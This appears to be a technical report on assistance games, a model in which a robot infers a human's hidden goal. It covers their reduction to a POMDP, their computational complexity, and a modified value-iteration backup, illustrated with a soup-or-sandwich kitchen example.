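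Suppose first that a policy pair is given. The coordinator builds its decision rule by working out what the human would do with each goal, and it copies the robot's action:

$$\delta_t(\theta) = \pi^H(h_t; \theta), \qquad a^R_t = \pi^R(h_t).$$

Suppose the game and the POMDP have the same starting state, the same goal and the same outcome for every chance event. Both players then take the same first actions in each, because the coordinator has copied them. The next world state and the common history are therefore also the same, and this reasoning applies again at every later step. All the rewards are equal, so the expected totals are too.

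Conversely, suppose we are given a policy for the coordinator. It may depend on the common history and on the rules the coordinator chose earlier. The players never see those rules, but they can reconstruct them one at a time. The first rule depends only on $s_0$, which both players saw, the second depends on $h_1$ and the first rule, and so on. Each player can therefore compute the current pair $(\delta_t, a^R_t)$ from the common history. The human takes the action $\delta_t(\theta)$ and the robot takes $a^R_t$. The step-by-step comparison again shows that the rewards are equal.

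The robot can simulate the coordinator even though the coordinator's actions include a decision rule for the human, because the robot can compute the rule's whole table without knowing which entry the human will use. Mahajan and Mannan explain that every controller can carry out the coordinator's calculations, since the coordinator is fictitious and uses only common information. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said in their proof of the theorem that the robot can do this, a reviewer of their conference submission saw a contradiction, since the coordinator also chooses the human's rule, and called the proof wrong or unclear.

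The argument uses only deterministic policies. This doesn't lower the best achievable value, because the value of a randomized pair is an average over deterministic pairs, and at least one of them must be as good as the average. For example, the coin-tossing human in the kitchen is an even mixture of two decision rules: "tomato for soup, bread for a sandwich" and "always bread". If the robot cooks soup after tomato and a sandwich after bread, the two rules have values of 4.7 and 2.6. Their average is 3.65, the value found earlier for the coin-tosser.

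### The robot's belief is enough

Every POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the belief about the hidden state. In an assistance game, the coordinator can see the world state, so it needs a belief only about $\theta$. This is also the robot's belief, because the robot and the coordinator have the same information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this conclusion in their Corollary 1: some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The human's action also depends on $\theta$, through the decision rule. The policies have the form

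$$a^R = \pi^R(s, b), \qquad a^H = \pi^H(s, b; \theta).$$

If the game has a fixed number of steps, they may also depend on how many are left.

The corollary applies to the two policies as a pair. If the human used another policy, such as one that switches between signals depending on what happened ten steps earlier, the robot might need the full history to predict the human's next action. Nayyar and colleagues point out that, for this reason, one cannot derive the result by fixing one player's policy and simplifying the other's.

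The best value from state $s$ and belief $b$ satisfies

$$V_t(s, b) = \max_{\delta,\, a^R} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \Big[ R(s, \delta(\theta), a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \delta(\theta), a^R)\, V_{t+1}\big(s', b^{\delta, \delta(\theta)}\big) \Big].$$

This is the usual POMDP backup, with the pair $(\delta, a^R)$ as the action.

### The meaning of an action depends on the rule

In the value equation, $b^{\delta, a}$ is the belief after the human takes action $a$ under the rule $\delta$:

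$$b^{\delta, a}(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a]\; b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta') = a]\; b(\theta')}.$$

A decision rule sorts the goals into groups, one for each action. When the robot sees the human's action, it rules out the goals outside the matching group and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

The new belief therefore depends on the whole rule. In the kitchen example, the human's choice of bread can leave the probability of soup at 0.6 or lower it to 0, depending on what the human would have done with the other goal.

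Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, describe a basic difference between teams and single controllers. A single controller that remembers everything can update its belief from its action and its new observation, regardless of how it chose the action, because it already has all the information that went into the choice. In a team, one controller's action can reveal its private information to the others, and what it reveals depends on the rule used to choose the action. The coordinator's problem still fits the definition of a POMDP because the coordinator's action is that rule.

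In *Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem*, Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues (2021) use a coordinator for two agents that decide at each step whether to exchange their private states, which incurs a penalty. The coordinator updates its belief about those states even when neither agent chooses to communicate, because it knows in which states their rules would have required communication.

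### The four decision rules in the kitchen

In the soup-or-sandwich game, the coordinator initially assigns soup a probability of 0.6 and can give the human one of four decision rules. After seeing the ingredient, it updates this probability and has the robot cook the more probable meal. If the updated probability of soup is $p$, the meal is worth $4 \max(p, 1-p)$ on average.

| Ingredient for soup | Ingredient for a sandwich | Probability of soup after bread | Probability of soup after tomato | Reward from the ingredient | Reward from the meal | Total |
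|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Bread | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Bread | Tomato | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Bread | Bread | 0.6 | Never happens | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Tomato | Tomato | Never happens | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The joint optimum is to prepare tomato for soup and bread for a sandwich. Compared with always preparing bread, this lowers the average reward from the ingredient by 0.3 but raises the average reward from the meal by 1.6.

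The reverse rule, in which a human who wants a sandwich prepares a tomato, is worth only 0.1 less. Both rules reveal the goal to the robot, but preparing tomato instead of bread lowers the value by 0.5 when the human wants soup and by 1 when the human wants a sandwich. If the probability of soup is $p$, assigning tomato to soup is worth $5 - 0.5p$ and the reverse rule is worth $4 + p$. Assigning tomato to soup is therefore better as long as soup is less than twice as likely as a sandwich ($p < 2/3$).

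The human's best action for a given goal can thus change with the robot's belief. A human who wants soup should prepare tomato if the robot gives soup a probability of 0.6, but bread if that probability is 0.8.

A simpler method than choosing both policies at once is to improve one at a time, holding the other fixed, until neither can be improved. In the kitchen, this search can stop at 3.4, with a human who always prepares bread and a robot that always cooks soup. Mahajan and Mannan warn that a pair found this way can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the method as an approximation, and their theorem can justify using the robot's belief in it instead of the full history.

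The number of goals can be infinite. In the office-supplies game, $\theta$ can be any number between 0 and 1, and a decision rule divides this interval among the human's three actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that, in the optimal pair, the human makes one paperclip and one staple whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). At the upper end of this range, two paperclips followed by the robot's 90 are worth $92\theta = 51$, the same as one of each item followed by 50 of each. An expert who ignores the robot makes one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, signaling raises the total from 69 to about 69.3, a much smaller gain than in the kitchen.

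### Both players have to know the plan

The pair can achieve the coordinator's value only if the robot knows which decision rule the human is following. Suppose the human prepares tomato when they want soup, but the robot expects the reverse rule. The robot then cooks the wrong meal every time, and the pair earns 0.7 on average. They would do much better if the human never tried to signal and the robot always cooked soup.

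This can happen even if both players calculate perfectly. If the probability of soup is exactly 2/3, both signaling rules are optimal and worth about 4.67. If the human picks one and the robot picks the other, they earn 0.67. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this coordination problem in a footnote and left it for future work. A conference reviewer asked them to say more about it.

Two machines can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance on how to break ties. Zhang and colleagues go further and let each agent run the coordinator's calculations for itself. Their planner uses random simulations, so two agents could easily end up with different plans. They prevent this by giving all the agents the same random number generator, so they all build the same search tree.

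In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reduction assumes a designer can program both players, which may not be feasible when one of them is a person. They add that the optimal policies might still help train people to be better teachers, and they see a need for research on how two independent players arrive at a matching pair of policies.

Players may not need to agree on some conventions in advance. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac observe that if both players can independently find the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, the robot will know the goal after a single step. This is difficult in the kitchen example because two unambiguous matches have nearly the same value. Real people would probably choose tomato for soup because tomatoes remind them of soup, but the model doesn't include that association.

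Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare regret bounds with and without a small prior agreement in their repeated game, where both players learn as they play. They measure regret against $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value. Without any agreement, their bound on total regret after $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the players first agree on a code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds after 10,000 rounds are 1,000 without the code and 100 with it. These bounds apply to particular algorithms, so they don't show that players without a code must do ten times worse.

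### When the human does not know everything

The reduction also depends on what each player knows. In an assistance game, the human knows the full hidden state, including $\theta$. *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) studies a more general case in which neither agent sees the full state, but one sees everything the other sees and does.

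For example, suppose the human tastes a tomato to find out whether it is ripe. The taste is only weak evidence, and the robot doesn't observe it, so the robot doesn't know what the human now believes about the tomato. To predict what the human will do, the robot needs a probability for each belief the human might have.

Xie and colleagues prove that the better-informed agent can act optimally using only its belief about the world, and the other agent using only a probability distribution over those beliefs, so neither has to remember its full history. If the agents' observations together reveal the state of the world, the better-informed agent knows the state. The other agent's distribution over beliefs then becomes an ordinary belief about the state, and Xie and colleagues recover the result for assistance games.

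Letting the goal change during the game adds little difficulty to the coordinator's problem. Nayyar and colleagues describe a special case in which all controllers see a global state and each other's past actions, and each also has a private local state that changes over time. Controllers in this model can forget their earlier local states without any loss. An assistance game is the version in which only the human has a local state, the goal. If the goal could change at random between steps, the coordinator's belief update would have to include those changes, but the coordinator would still need only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states.

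### When the robot has private observations

Private observations for the robot complicate the coordinator's problem much more. Suppose the robot has a sensor that the human can't see, with two possible readings at each step. After ten steps there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences of readings. The human doesn't know which sequence the robot has seen, so the human can no longer calculate the robot's belief. The coordinator has to include the sequence in its hidden state, and instead of a single action it has to give the robot a rule that specifies an action for each possible sequence. Xie and colleagues note that if the less-informed agent has private observations, both agents' policies depend on their histories.

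The general model of Emmons and colleagues allows this, and it also lets each player take actions that affect what the other observes.

Sharing the readings after a delay still stops the growth. If the human sees each reading three steps after the robot does, only the latest three readings are private at any time, and they have eight possible sequences however long the game lasts. Nayyar and colleagues treat this case as delayed sharing. A designer who wants to use the reduction therefore has a reason to make the robot display what it senses, even with a delay.

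### Chains of command and other sharing patterns

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends one-sided sharing to larger teams. The players form a chain in which each one knows everything that the player below it knows. The paper's example is a line of self-driving vehicles, where each vehicle passes all its data to the one behind it. With two players, this is the same as one-sided sharing, and the paper lists the work on assistance games as an earlier case.

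Peralez and colleagues use the chain to simplify the planner's choice at each step. A general method has to compare combinations of rules for all the players at once. With a chain, and with the players' later behavior held fixed, the planner can start with the player at the bottom, who knows least, choose an action based on what that player knows, and then move up one player at a time, with more information available at each level. They show that this preserves optimality and cuts the computing time exponentially. In an assistance game, the robot is at the bottom and the human is at the top, so the planner can fix the robot's plan and then choose the human's action for each goal separately.

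*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) applies a similar approach to a wider range of information-sharing patterns. It gives conditions under which the choice of rules for the whole team splits into separate choices for each agent, or into a sequence of choices. For several patterns, the resulting algorithms find nearly optimal policies in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

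In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) extend these results to agents that also decide what to tell each other. They concentrate on quasi-classical problems, which are roughly those where, if one agent's action affects what another observes, the second agent also knows what the first knew when it acted. They show that problems without this property can be intractable in general.

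The algorithms of Liu and colleagues convert each problem into one where beliefs based on common information don't depend on the agents' strategies. Assistance games don't have this property, since the robot sees the human's action but not the goal behind it. The robot's belief after seeing a tomato depends on the human's decision rule, and without that dependence the human could not use a tomato to ask for soup.

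## How hard the problem is

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but a very large number of actions. Whether this makes an assistance game easier to solve depends on how hard POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs are in general. Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory they need as their descriptions get longer. It works with yes-or-no questions, such as whether any policy has an expected total reward of at least $K$. Four classes of problems matter here:

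- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
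- NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than NEXP, and most believe that P is smaller than NP and NP is smaller than PSPACE.

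### One agent and two

Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete. They compare this with earlier results by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis for a single agent. All the results assume that the problem has fewer steps than states.

| Problem | Complexity | Worst-case time for exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | Polynomial |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | Exponential, with known algorithms |
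| Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential |

Doubly exponential time grows like $2^{2^n}$. This growth comes from the number of possible policies, each of which is a tree that branches on each observation. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2018) count these trees in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*. With two possible observations, a three-step tree has seven nodes, so an agent with three actions at each node has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ policies. A ten-step tree has 1,023 nodes, which gives about $10^{488}$ policies.

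A single agent in a POMDP has just as many policies, but its planner can find the best action after one sequence of observations without considering what the agent would do after another. In a team, the partner doesn't know which sequence the agent has seen, so the planner has to choose the actions for all the sequences together.

Aras and colleagues reduce the work by describing a policy as a selection from all possible sequences of actions and observations. The three-step example has only 129 sequences, and the number grows exponentially with the number of steps rather than doubly exponentially. Their method solved the four-step tiger problem in 72 seconds, while the best earlier algorithm took several hours. But finding the right selection can still take time exponential in the number of sequences.

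Peralez and colleagues cite proofs that approximating the best value to within a given error is also hard, and that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP that runs for infinitely many steps. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* describes a method that runs in polynomial time, but it gives each agent a fixed number of memory states and guarantees only a local optimum.

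### Why the NEXP proof needs two private views

Bernstein and colleagues prove hardness with a puzzle about tiling a square grid. The puzzle specifies the types of tile, which types may lie next to each other, and which type goes in the top left corner. The grid's width is written in binary, so a short description can define an enormous grid. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

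They turn the puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and shows each agent one of them, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The agents lose 1 if the tiles break a rule, for example if tiles for neighboring squares don't fit together or if the agents name different tiles for the same square. Otherwise they get 0.

Neither agent knows which square the other has, so each policy has to specify a tile for every square. The agents can be sure of getting 0 only if both policies describe the same valid tiling. For a grid with about a million squares on each side, revealing the positions takes 80 steps, but each policy has to cover about $10^{12}$ squares.

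This proof doesn't apply to assistance games, because the robot has no private observations. If the first agent could see the second agent's square, it could choose a tile to suit that square, and the pair might avoid every penalty without having a valid tiling.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that general Dec-POMDPs remain NEXP-complete even when agents can see each other's actions and communicate indirectly through them.

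### Counting the coordinator's actions

A decision rule can assign any of the human's actions to each goal, so the number of ways to combine a rule with a robot action is

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|.$$

With ten goals and ten actions for each player, the reduced POMDP has $10^{11}$ actions. Adding one goal multiplies that number by ten, while the number of hidden states rises only from $10|S|$ to $11|S|$.

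Malik and colleagues measured the effect in their version of the kitchen, where the human and the robot prepare a recipe together. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, one for each ingredient and one for doing nothing. The table shows how long standard value iteration took to solve the coordinator's POMDP.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds |
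| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory |
| 5 | 729 | Ran out of memory |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory |

The computer had 16 GB of memory. With three ingredients, the same method didn't finish within two hours.

The time rises much faster than the number of actions because a two-step plan contains four actions, one now and one after each of the three things the human might do. Before any plans are deleted, there are $27^4$ (about 530,000) with two recipes and $81^4$ (about 43 million) with three.

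The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues study has $10^{400}$ possible houses, so a planner couldn't write down even one decision rule. If the human had only two actions, the number of possible rules would have about $3 \times 10^{399}$ digits.

### What "exponentially lower" means

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the complexity of solving the coordinator's POMDP is exponentially lower than the NEXP-hard bound for a general Dec-POMDP. It is lower because the hidden state doesn't have to include the agents' exponentially many possible observation histories.

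Every assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, so the general result puts an upper limit on how hard assistance games are. The comparison doesn't show that they were NEXP-hard to begin with, because a special case can be much easier than the class it belongs to. The tiling puzzle, for example, has no obvious counterpart when only one player has a private view.

Assistance games are still hard to solve after they are reduced to POMDPs, because POMDPs are themselves hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the reduced problem "still has a much larger action space". Ten years later, after further improvements to the method, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still considered planning over beliefs too slow for a robot to do while helping someone.

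### Assistance games are in PSPACE

An assistance game is in PSPACE if its description lists all the states, actions and goals, and the number of steps is polynomial in the length of that description. This doesn't follow directly from the PSPACE result for POMDPs, which bounds difficulty in terms of the length of a description that lists every action, because the coordinator's list of actions is exponentially longer than the description of the game. The following argument that the game is in PSPACE is original to this report.

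The coordinator's policy is a tree with one node for each common history. Every node holds a decision rule and a robot action. The tree may be exponentially large, but a program can guess and evaluate it one branch at a time:

1. At each node, the program guesses a decision rule and a robot action. There are exponentially many rules, but each one is a table with only $|\Theta|$ entries.
2. For every goal, it keeps the probability that the human has this goal and that play reaches the node. It multiplies each probability by the discounted reward at the node and adds the results to a running total.
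3. It visits the next nodes one by one and erases each branch when it has finished with it.
4. At the end, it compares the total with $K$.

The program only has to store the path from the root to the current node, which has at most one table per step. The running total is a sum of exponentially many numbers, but it has only polynomially many digits.

The program relies on guessing correctly. Savitch's theorem shows that a program without guesses can do the same job with at most the square of the memory, which is still polynomial. The large number of decision rules therefore increases the running time, but the memory needed stays polynomial.

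### Hidden goals and quantified formulas

For a lower limit on the difficulty, a natural starting point is the hidden-goal MDP, in which the human follows a fixed policy. Fern and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete even when the world is deterministic. It belongs to PSPACE because it is a POMDP of polynomial size. To prove that it is hard, they use quantified Boolean formulas, such as

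$$\forall x_1\, \exists x_2\; (x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2).$$

The formula means that, whatever the value of $x_1$, some value of $x_2$ makes both clauses true. A clause is a group of variables joined by "or", some of which may be negated. The formula is true because $x_2$ can always take the opposite value to $x_1$. Deciding whether such formulas are true when they have many alternating variables is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

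Fern and colleagues turn the formula into a game. Each clause is a possible goal, and the human is assigned one at random. The players go through the variables in order. The human sets each "for all" variable by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets each "there exists" variable. The world state records which variable comes next and whether the human's clause is true yet. The assistant earns 1 if the clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise.

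The assistant can see whether the human's clause is true yet, but this doesn't help it. Once the clause is true, the reward is certain. Until then, the human could have any of the clauses that are still false, so the assistant must choose values that make all of them true. It can be sure of earning 1 only if it can make every clause true whatever the coin tosses are, which means that the formula is true.

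Compare a false formula:

$$\forall x_1\, \exists x_2\; (x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_1 \lor \lnot x_2).$$

If $x_1$ is true, both clauses are true. If $x_1$ is false, any value of $x_2$ makes one clause true and the other false, and the assistant has to guess which clause the human has. The best expected reward is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$.

For ordinary POMDPs with a deterministic world, the same kind of question is only NP-complete. The hidden-goal MDP is harder because the human still acts randomly.

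### Adapting the proof to a human who optimizes

This proof does not apply directly to the full assistance game. A human who wanted a high reward wouldn't toss a coin. In the second formula, they would make $x_1$ true and always earn 1, even though the formula is false. The construction also uses transitions that depend on the goal, since the same value of $x_2$ makes one human's clause true and not another's, but the transition probabilities $T$ in an assistance game don't depend on the goal. The world state could store the values of all the variables instead, but with $n$ variables this would take $2^n$ states.

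A different game, also original to this report, avoids both problems. Chance sets the "for all" variables and the robot sets the others. The world state shows only the latest variable and its value. At each step the human can wait or stop the game. Stopping earns 1 if the latest value makes the human's clause true, and 0 otherwise. Waiting earns nothing.

The human's best policy is to wait until their clause becomes true and then stop. Stopping is the human's only way to signal, and it ends the game, so as long as play continues, the robot has to choose values that work for every clause that is still false. The pair can be sure of earning 1 exactly when the formula is true.

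Here the human optimizes, and whether the game stops depends on the human's action, not directly on the goal. Assistance games with a polynomial number of steps are therefore PSPACE-complete, like POMDPs, even if each player has only two actions.

### A single exchange is already hard

The games built from formulas need many steps, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even if the human acts once and the robot replies once. In their Lemma C.1, the reward is always 0 or 1 and the human's action has no direct effect on it, so the action serves only as a signal. It is NP-hard to find a pair of policies guaranteed to achieve more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

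The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose a given number $k$ of sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ of the best coverage.

Suppose someone wants one of six books, all equally likely. The robot can bring one of three boxes. Box A contains books 1, 2 and 3, box B contains books 4, 5 and 6, and box C contains books 2, 3, 4 and 5. The person can communicate only by ringing a bell once or twice. The pair earns 1 if the box the robot brings contains the right book.

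| Boxes the robot brings after one ring and two rings | Books the person can get | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | All six | 1 |
| A and C | 1 to 5 | 5/6 |
| B and C | 2 to 6 | 5/6 |
| C both times | 2 to 5 | 4/6 |

To find the best policies, the planner has to find the two boxes that cover the most books. Box C has the most books but is not in the best pair. With three boxes, trying every pair is easy, but with 100 boxes and 20 signals there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ selections.

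The general proof translates any coverage problem in the same way. Each element becomes a goal, and all goals are equally likely. Each set becomes a robot action, and the human has $k$ actions. The reward is 1 if the robot's set contains the human's element.

**From sets to policies.** Given any $k$ sets, we can assign one to each human action. If the human's element is in at least one of these sets, the human takes the action assigned to the first set that contains it, and the robot replies with that set. The expected reward is the fraction of all elements that the $k$ sets cover.

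A deterministic robot policy has one reply for each of the $k$ human actions, so it uses at most $k$ different sets. Whatever the human does, the pair can earn 1 only if one of those sets contains the human's element, so the expected reward is at most the fraction of elements the sets cover.

A planner can replace a randomized robot policy with a deterministic one that does at least as well, in polynomial time. For each human action, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal, then picks the robot's reply with the highest expected reward.

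The best expected reward therefore equals the best coverage as a fraction of all elements. A fast algorithm that always found policies worth, say, 70% of the best value would also find sets with at least 70% of the best coverage, and Feige showed that finding such sets is NP-hard.

Feige showed that it is NP-hard even to distinguish a collection in which some $k$ sets cover everything from one in which no $k$ sets cover much more than 63%, let alone to find good sets. In the corresponding games, it would be hard for a planner to determine whether perfect cooperation is possible or the players must fail more than a third of the time.

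This explains why Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure regret in their repeated game against 63% of the best value. They prove that for any larger fraction, unless RP equals NP, no efficient learning algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds and depends only polynomially on the size of the game. RP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve without false positives. In their proof, a learner plays the coverage game with random goals. If its regret grew slowly enough, one of its policy pairs would soon show whether $k$ sets can cover everything. The 63% limit is exact, because they also give an efficient algorithm that reaches it.

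### When a single exchange is easy

Choosing either player's policy is easy if the other's is fixed. The human picks the best action for each goal given the robot's replies, and the robot uses Bayes' rule, as above, given the human's policy. Choosing both policies together is hard unless one player has few enough policies to try them all.

If the number of human actions is fixed, a planner can try every robot policy and work out the human's best response to each. This takes about

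$$|A^R|^{|A^H|} \cdot |A^H| \cdot |\Theta|$$

calculations, which is polynomial when $|A^H|$ is a constant. With two human actions and 1,000 possible replies, there are a million robot policies to try, however many goals there are.

If the number of goals is fixed, the planner can try every decision rule for the human instead and find the robot's best replies. This takes about

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |\Theta| \cdot |A^R|$$

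calculations. With two goals and 1,000 human actions, there are again a million rules.

Assistance games are NP-hard to solve even when the robot has only two actions. Suppose each possible goal is a clause of a Boolean formula. The human names a variable in their clause, the robot replies "true" or "false", and the pair earns 1 if that value makes the clause true. A robot policy then assigns a value to every variable, and the pair can always earn 1 only if some assignment makes all the clauses true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

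In longer games, fixing the number of human actions no longer makes the problem easy, since the game with stopping and waiting is PSPACE-hard with only two human actions. The problem is still easy when the number of goals is fixed. When the human follows a deterministic rule, each human action can only rule out goals, so from a given starting state the coordinator can reach at most $2^{|\Theta|} - 1$ beliefs, one for each non-empty set of remaining goals. The coordinator's problem is then an ordinary MDP with at most $|S| \cdot (2^{|\Theta|} - 1)$ states.

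Each world state has just under $(1 + |A^H|)^{|\Theta|}$ decision rules to consider, summed over all sets of remaining goals. With six recipes and three human actions, this is about 4,100 rules, or about 12,300 combinations of a rule and one of the robot's three actions. A general POMDP solver does much more work because it plans for every possible belief, including those the players can never reach.

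### Sharing information after a delay

If both players have private observations, sharing them after a delay limits how much the coordinator has to track, but the problem is still hard. Even with a one-step delay, each player's newest observation is private, so the coordinator has to choose both players' rules together.

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* shows that, without further assumptions, choosing the best combination of rules at a single step is NP-hard even for two agents. The expected value is linear in each agent's rule when the other's is fixed, but it need not be concave in both together. Improving one rule at a time can therefore stop at a pair that is not the best, as it did in the kitchen example.

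The quasi-polynomial algorithms in the same work require the agents' combined observations to be informative enough about the state. Under one-step delayed sharing, they also require the state to split into a separate part for each agent, which only that agent's actions affect, and the team's reward to be a sum of rewards for the parts. The planner can then choose each agent's rule separately.

These algorithms don't allow the robot's belief to depend on the human's decision rule, as it does in assistance games, so they don't fit these games even though the human knows everything the robot knows and the players together observe the whole state, including the goal. In the example with the books, one ring could stand for any group of books, and choosing the groups is the hard part of the problem. An algorithm that found nearly optimal policies for all such games in quasi-polynomial time would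 also solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

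## Letting the human best-respond inside the backup

The coordinator's POMDP is slow to solve because it treats every decision rule for the human as a separate action. Malik and colleagues showed in 2018 that once a solver has fixed a plan for the robot, it can find the human's best action for each goal separately, using value vectors it has already computed. This changes one formula in the backup, and the solver then only has to search the robot's plans.

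### The standard and modified updates

A robot plan $\sigma = (a^R, v)$ specifies the robot's action now and the plan $v(a^H)$ with which it continues after each human action. Suppose the human knows this plan as well as the goal. The human can then calculate the value of each action:

$$Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta) = R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

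This is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. The last factor is a single entry of a value vector for the next time step, which a solver working backwards from the end has already computed. The human in an assistance game can base a decision on this one entry because they know the whole hidden state $(s, \theta)$. The agent in an ordinary POMDP doesn't know the hidden state, so it has to average over the entries for all possible states.

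The standard backup for the coordinator's POMDP doesn't use this fact. It combines the robot's plan with every decision rule $\delta$ and computes a vector for each combination:

$$\text{Standard:} \quad \alpha_{\delta, \sigma}(s, \theta) = Q_\sigma(s, \delta(\theta); \theta).$$

The modified backup computes one vector for each robot plan:

$$\text{Modified:} \quad \alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = \max_{a^H} Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta).$$

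In the standard version, the continuations $v(a^H)$ contain both robot actions and decision rules for the human's later moves. In the modified version, they contain only robot actions, because the solver has already worked out the human's best responses to them.

In Malik and colleagues' version, the reward depends only on the state, so it stands outside the maximum. When the human's actions have rewards of their own, as in the soup-or-sandwich game, the reward has to go inside the maximum, because the human takes it into account when choosing. The robot's plans in their version also branch only on the human's action. If chance also affects the world, the robot sees the new world state too, and its plan needs a continuation for each combination of human action and new state.

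With a fixed human model, the designer can specify the probability of every human action before planning starts. When the human best-responds, those probabilities depend on what the robot will do later, so the solver computes them as it works backwards. Malik and colleagues describe the result as a POMDP whose dynamics change over time and whose only actions are the robot's.

### The four robot plans in the kitchen

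In the soup-or-sandwich game, the human moves first, so a robot plan consists of one reply to bread and one to tomato. The table lists the human's best response to each of the four plans and the resulting total reward.

| Reply to bread | Reply to tomato | Best response if the goal is soup | Best response if the goal is a sandwich | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Soup | Tomato: 0.5 + 4 | Bread: 1 + 4 | (4.5, 5) |
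| Soup | Sandwich | Bread: 1 + 4 | Tomato: 0 + 4 | (5, 4) |
| Soup | Soup | Bread: 1 + 4 | Bread: 1 + 0 | (5, 1) |
| Sandwich | Sandwich | Bread: 1 + 0 | Bread: 1 + 4 | (1, 5) |

Under the first plan, a human who wants soup can earn 4.5 by preparing tomato or 1 by preparing bread, so the first entry is 4.5. A human who wants a sandwich can earn 5 with bread or 0 with tomato, so the second entry is 5.

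The solver can delete the last two plans, because always cooking soup is never better than the second plan and always cooking a sandwich is never better than the first. The remaining two are the signaling conventions. Weighting their vectors by the robot's belief gives values of 4.7 and 4.6 at the prior, and the best convention changes when the probability of soup passes 2/3. Comparing the human's decision rules gave the same results.

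In this game, the search over robot plans is the same size as the search over human decision rules, but only the number of decision rules grows with the number of goals. With ten goals instead of two, the human would have 1,024 decision rules, while a robot that can cook two meals would still have four plans.

Under the modified update, a plan's value also depends on how the robot would respond to actions that the human doesn't currently take. Against a human who always prepares bread, the first and last plans both have the vector $(1, 5)$. Against a human who responds to the robot's plan, the first plan has the vector $(4.5, 5)$, because offering soup in reply to a tomato gives the human a reason to prepare one.

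### The algorithm step by step

Malik and colleagues build the update into value iteration in their Algorithm 1. For a game that ends at time $T$, it works as follows:

1. Start at the end of the game with a set of trivial plans, which contain no further actions.
2. Go back one time step at a time, from $T - 1$ to 0, and repeat steps 3 to 7 each time.
3. Store the current set of plans as $\Gamma_{t+1}$. These are the possible continuations.
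4. Form every plan that begins at time $t$, by combining each robot action with every way of assigning a continuation to each human action.
5. For each new plan $\sigma$ and each hidden state $(s, \theta)$, calculate $Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta)$ for all the human's actions.
6. Enter the highest of these values in the plan's value vector. The published algorithm has a weighted average here instead of a maximum, so that it also covers humans who make mistakes. For a perfectly rational human, all the weight is on the best action.
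7. Delete the plans that are not best at any belief.
8. When the loop has reached time 0, calculate each remaining plan's value at the starting belief and choose the best plan.

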